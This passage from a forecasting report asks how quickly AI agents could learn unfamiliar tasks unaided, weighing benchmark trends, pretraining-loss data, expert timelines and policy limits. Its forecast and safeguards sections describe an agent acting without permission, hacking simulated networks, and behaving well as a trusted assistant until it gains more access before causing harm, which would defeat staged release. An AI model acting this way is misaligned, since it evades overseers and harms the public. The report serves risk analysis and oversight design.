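How long machines take to match people's sample efficiency depends more on how quickly their efficiency doubles than on the size of the gap. Making the gap a thousand times larger, from a hundredfold to a hundred-thousandfold, lengthens the wait by a factor of 2.5. Going from a three-month doubling time to an 18-month one lengthens it by a factor of six. Whether people are a thousand or ten thousand times as efficient as machines therefore matters less to the forecast than the speed of research, which is harder to predict.

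### When trends break

Dorner gives a good reason not to extend these curves very far. On one simulated walking task, the trend implied that a program would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. That is almost certainly impossible, so the doublings had to slow down or stop.

Extrapolating from early ARC-AGI-3 scores would have erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. The best score in the benchmark's standard harness tripled from 0.5% in March 2026 to 1.5% in June. Another tripling would have brought it to 4.5% in September, but it reached 62.7%.

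Some of the jump comes from the scoring, because the test stops an agent at five times the human number of actions. Improving from fifty times the human number to six times would not change the score, but improving from there to parity would raise it from zero to the maximum. ARC Prize also found that models tend to play efficiently as soon as they understand a game, so the average rises sharply when they come to understand many games at once. A forecaster watching the average would therefore have had almost no warning of the jump.

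A second break in trend became public in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model assigns to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

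A lower loss can come from more data, a larger model or a better algorithm, so these figures don't directly measure sample efficiency. But they suggest that new models start unfamiliar tasks with better priors.

The forecast depends partly on what caused the speed-up. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress will slow again once OpenAI has worked through the backlog. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test sample was small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

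Loss also misses large gains in capability. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

### Forecasts more than a decade apart

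The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

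Their main evidence is an 11-week METR study of Anthropic, described in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models had been gaining 29 points a year on a combined benchmark since October 2025, up from 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and stressed how uncertain that guess was. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check.

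The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's may have doubled a year later for the same reason. If so, each company has had one speed-up, and neither is much evidence that AI research is now accelerating itself.

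The group's record is also a reason for some caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Their forecasts also change a lot. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

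In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo predicts that limitations such as data inefficiency "will melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates. He expects automated researchers to fix the problem, but doesn't claim that machines already learn from experience as well as people do.

Dwarkesh Patel, who has long argued that models lack basic learning abilities, now largely agrees about the timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel's view changed mainly because models went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Patel thinks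 models are even better suited to AI research, because developers care whether a method works and don't need a theory of why.

Patel has changed position on how long sample inefficiency will last, but still thinks the models learn poorly on the job. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be Patel's video editor.

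Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, he put the chance of rapid self-improvement through software alone at 10% to 20% over the next three years. This would require enormous progress with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed real-world data, and he doesn't think the evidence shows that such progress is possible. His forecast therefore leaves much more room for real experience to remain a bottleneck.

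Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how organisations learn. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through safety-critical fields, because people often discover how a complex system fails only by using it. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting infections that doctors had already noticed. A hospital that has been through this will try the next tool on a few wards first, which protects patients but also gives the developer less experience to learn from.

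In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept more of the case for rapid change. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and still expect people and organisations to determine how fast change happens.

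These limits are a good guide to how fast hospitals and banks will adopt AI. They give less protection against an agent acting without permission, since it doesn't have to pass a hospital's trial or satisfy a regulator first.

All these forecasters accept that AI is improving very fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They mainly disagree about whether automated research will produce AI that learns better on other tasks. The METR study and the results in mathematics provide little evidence on that question, because both involve answers a computer can check.

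### A forecast by activity

The following forecast is original to this report. It combines simple arithmetic with judgement and assumes that governments and developers impose no major new restrictions.

The protection in a field counts as gone when a leading AI system could learn an unfamiliar task there as well as a competent professional within 30 days of its first real trial. The system may use a thousand software copies, ten robots or one laboratory, which is what a small, well-funded group could assemble, but nobody may teach it the task.

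| Activity | Gone by end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | 97% | 99% | 99% | Gone already |
| Persuasion and ordinary fraud | 95% | 98% | 99% | Gone already |
| Robots in structured settings | 35% | 80% | 95% | 2027 to 2033 |
| Robots in open settings | 3% | 35% | 65% | 2029 to 2045 |
| Laboratory biology | 3% | 25% | 55% | 2029 to 2050 |
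| Long-horizon strategy in human institutions | 1% | 8% | 25% | 2031 to after 2060 |

**Software and AI research.** Agents can practise on copies of most software and get results in seconds or hours. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into an unfamiliar simulated network, a small fraction of the 30-day limit. Small AI experiments are similarly quick, but researchers can learn some things only by training one of the largest models. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for such runs, so even one would exceed the limit.

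**Persuasion and ordinary fraud.** A thousand copies of an agent could hold tens of thousands of practice conversations in a day, and models are already about as persuasive as people. The main remaining doubt is how quickly banks and email providers would adapt.

**Robots in structured settings.** Structured settings include factories, warehouses and known race tracks. Ten robots working around the clock for 30 days would get 7,200 hours of practice, while Xue and colleagues' arm needed about one hour per task to reach an average success rate of 82%. Robots can therefore already get enough practice for many simple tasks. They still lack reliability and independence, and people still have to demonstrate the task and correct them. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which would be a good sign of progress but wouldn't show that they had learned without help.

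**Robots in open settings.** Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 10.8 million hours at 25 miles an hour. That is 1,500 times the 7,200 hours available to ten robots, so closing the gap would take 10.6 doublings of sample efficiency. This would take until mid-2029 if efficiency doubled every three months, or mid-2037 if it doubled every 12 months. The forecast weights these two cases equally, which gives a 35% chance of success by 2030 (65% in the fast case and 5% in the slow one) and a 65% chance by 2035 (95% and 35%).

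The comparison with Waymo could overestimate or underestimate how long the protection will last. Waymo's software probably didn't need all those miles to learn to drive well in cities, but after driving them it still had trouble with closed freeway lanes. Better simulators would shorten that time, and robots that need delicate hands may take longer than cars.

**Laboratory biology.** If each experiment takes five days, an agent can complete six learning rounds in 30 days. That can be enough when a laboratory tests many options at once, so delay alone won't stop an agent from learning simple procedures. The agent would also need skilled robot hands and the practical knowledge that books leave out. Robots good enough for structured work have an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and AI would then have perhaps a one-in-three chance of mastering the rest, so the chance of both is roughly 25%. But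 if an effect on an animal takes three months to appear, an agent could meet the 30-day limit only by predicting that effect accurately from other evidence.

**Long-horizon strategy.** An agent that must wait three months to see how a government or company responds can't finish one round of practice in 30 days, and running more copies doesn't help when there is only one institution. The agent would have to predict the response well enough to succeed with almost no practice. It might learn to do that over years as a trusted assistant, before it first attempts anything harmful. That possibility is the main reason the figure for 2035 is as high as 25%.

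### What would change these estimates

If gw is right about the backlog, the fall in OpenAI's loss should slow to roughly its old rate in 2027. If loss is still falling by about 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, the backlog explanation will look weak. The fast case would then deserve a weight of about two-thirds instead of half, which would raise the 2030 figure for robots in open settings from 35% to 45%. A return to the old rate would justify cutting the weight to a third and the figure to 25%.

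Patel suggests watching how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, by 2027. The number of hours an AI needs to learn a game will be more informative than whether it wins. An agent that learned a long, complicated commercial game in about as many hours as a person would have succeeded in a world much larger and less predictable than those in ARC-AGI-3.

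For robots, the clearest sign that the protection is weakening would be a machine that learned a new factory job without demonstrations or corrections and then completed it about 300 times in a row without failing. If a driverless fleet handled a new kind of road closure correctly after one or two mistakes, the estimate of how long the protection will last in open settings should be shortened.

If someone discovered the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, most of the table would immediately be out of date. The rows for biology and institutions would change least, because those domains depend more on waiting for results.

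The estimates would lengthen if no AI could replace the best human researchers by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's central argument would then have failed, and the slow case would look more likely. The estimates would also lengthen if scores on a new test of noisy, open-ended problems stayed low for a year or more, even with good harnesses, or if evidence showed that AI systems choose small experiments well but large ones badly.

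### Limits that people can impose

Sample inefficiency may disappear quickly in some fields, so people may prefer safeguards that don't depend on it, such as licences, controls on laboratories, staged deployment and limits on training.

A licence restricts who may operate a system and where. It works best when the activity is easy to see and the operator has something to lose. California's freeway ban on Waymo's cars would have worked just as well if the cars had needed far less data to learn. But a licence does little to stop a fraudster who never applies for one, and enforcing it requires inspectors for as long as the risk lasts.

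Laboratory access is probably the strongest of these limits for biology. Even an agent that needs very few trials must have somewhere to run them, materials, and a person or machine to handle those materials. Laboratories can check who is using their equipment, and suppliers can check who is buying. Some companies already run experiments that customers order over the internet, and they would have to check those orders as carefully as they would check a visitor. One careless supplier can undermine the others' checks, and these checks don't cover design work done entirely on a computer.

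Staged deployment means releasing a system to a few users first and expanding only if it behaves well. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 requests. If 100 customers each send it 20 requests a day for two weeks, it will handle 28,000 requests, with a 94% chance of at least one failure. If a million customers started on the first day, it would fail about 2,000 times that day. Small early stages therefore provide the main benefit of slow learning, which is time to notice a failure before it becomes common.

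Staged release works only if somebody recognises the failure and has the authority to stop the release. It can miss harm that takes months to appear, or an agent that behaves well until it has more access. If the agent keeps learning, each large update needs its own staged release. A developer can't stage the use of a model whose weights anyone can download.

Limits on training would act earlier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that each company adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes data sharing but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that such a limit would push companies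 towards more reinforcement learning and leave them free to look for better training methods while they wait.

A limit on pretraining loss would also be a poor substitute for the safety buffer because it would not account for improvements in the harness. A better harness made GPT-5.6 Sol a far more efficient learner on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its weights, and therefore without changing its pretraining loss. A limit meant to control how fast agents learn would also have to include direct tests of their learning speed, using the best harness available.

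Limits on developers are also hard to maintain if others can steal their models or methods. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A thief would not be bound by the developer's promises about staged release, but would still need a laboratory to run biology experiments.
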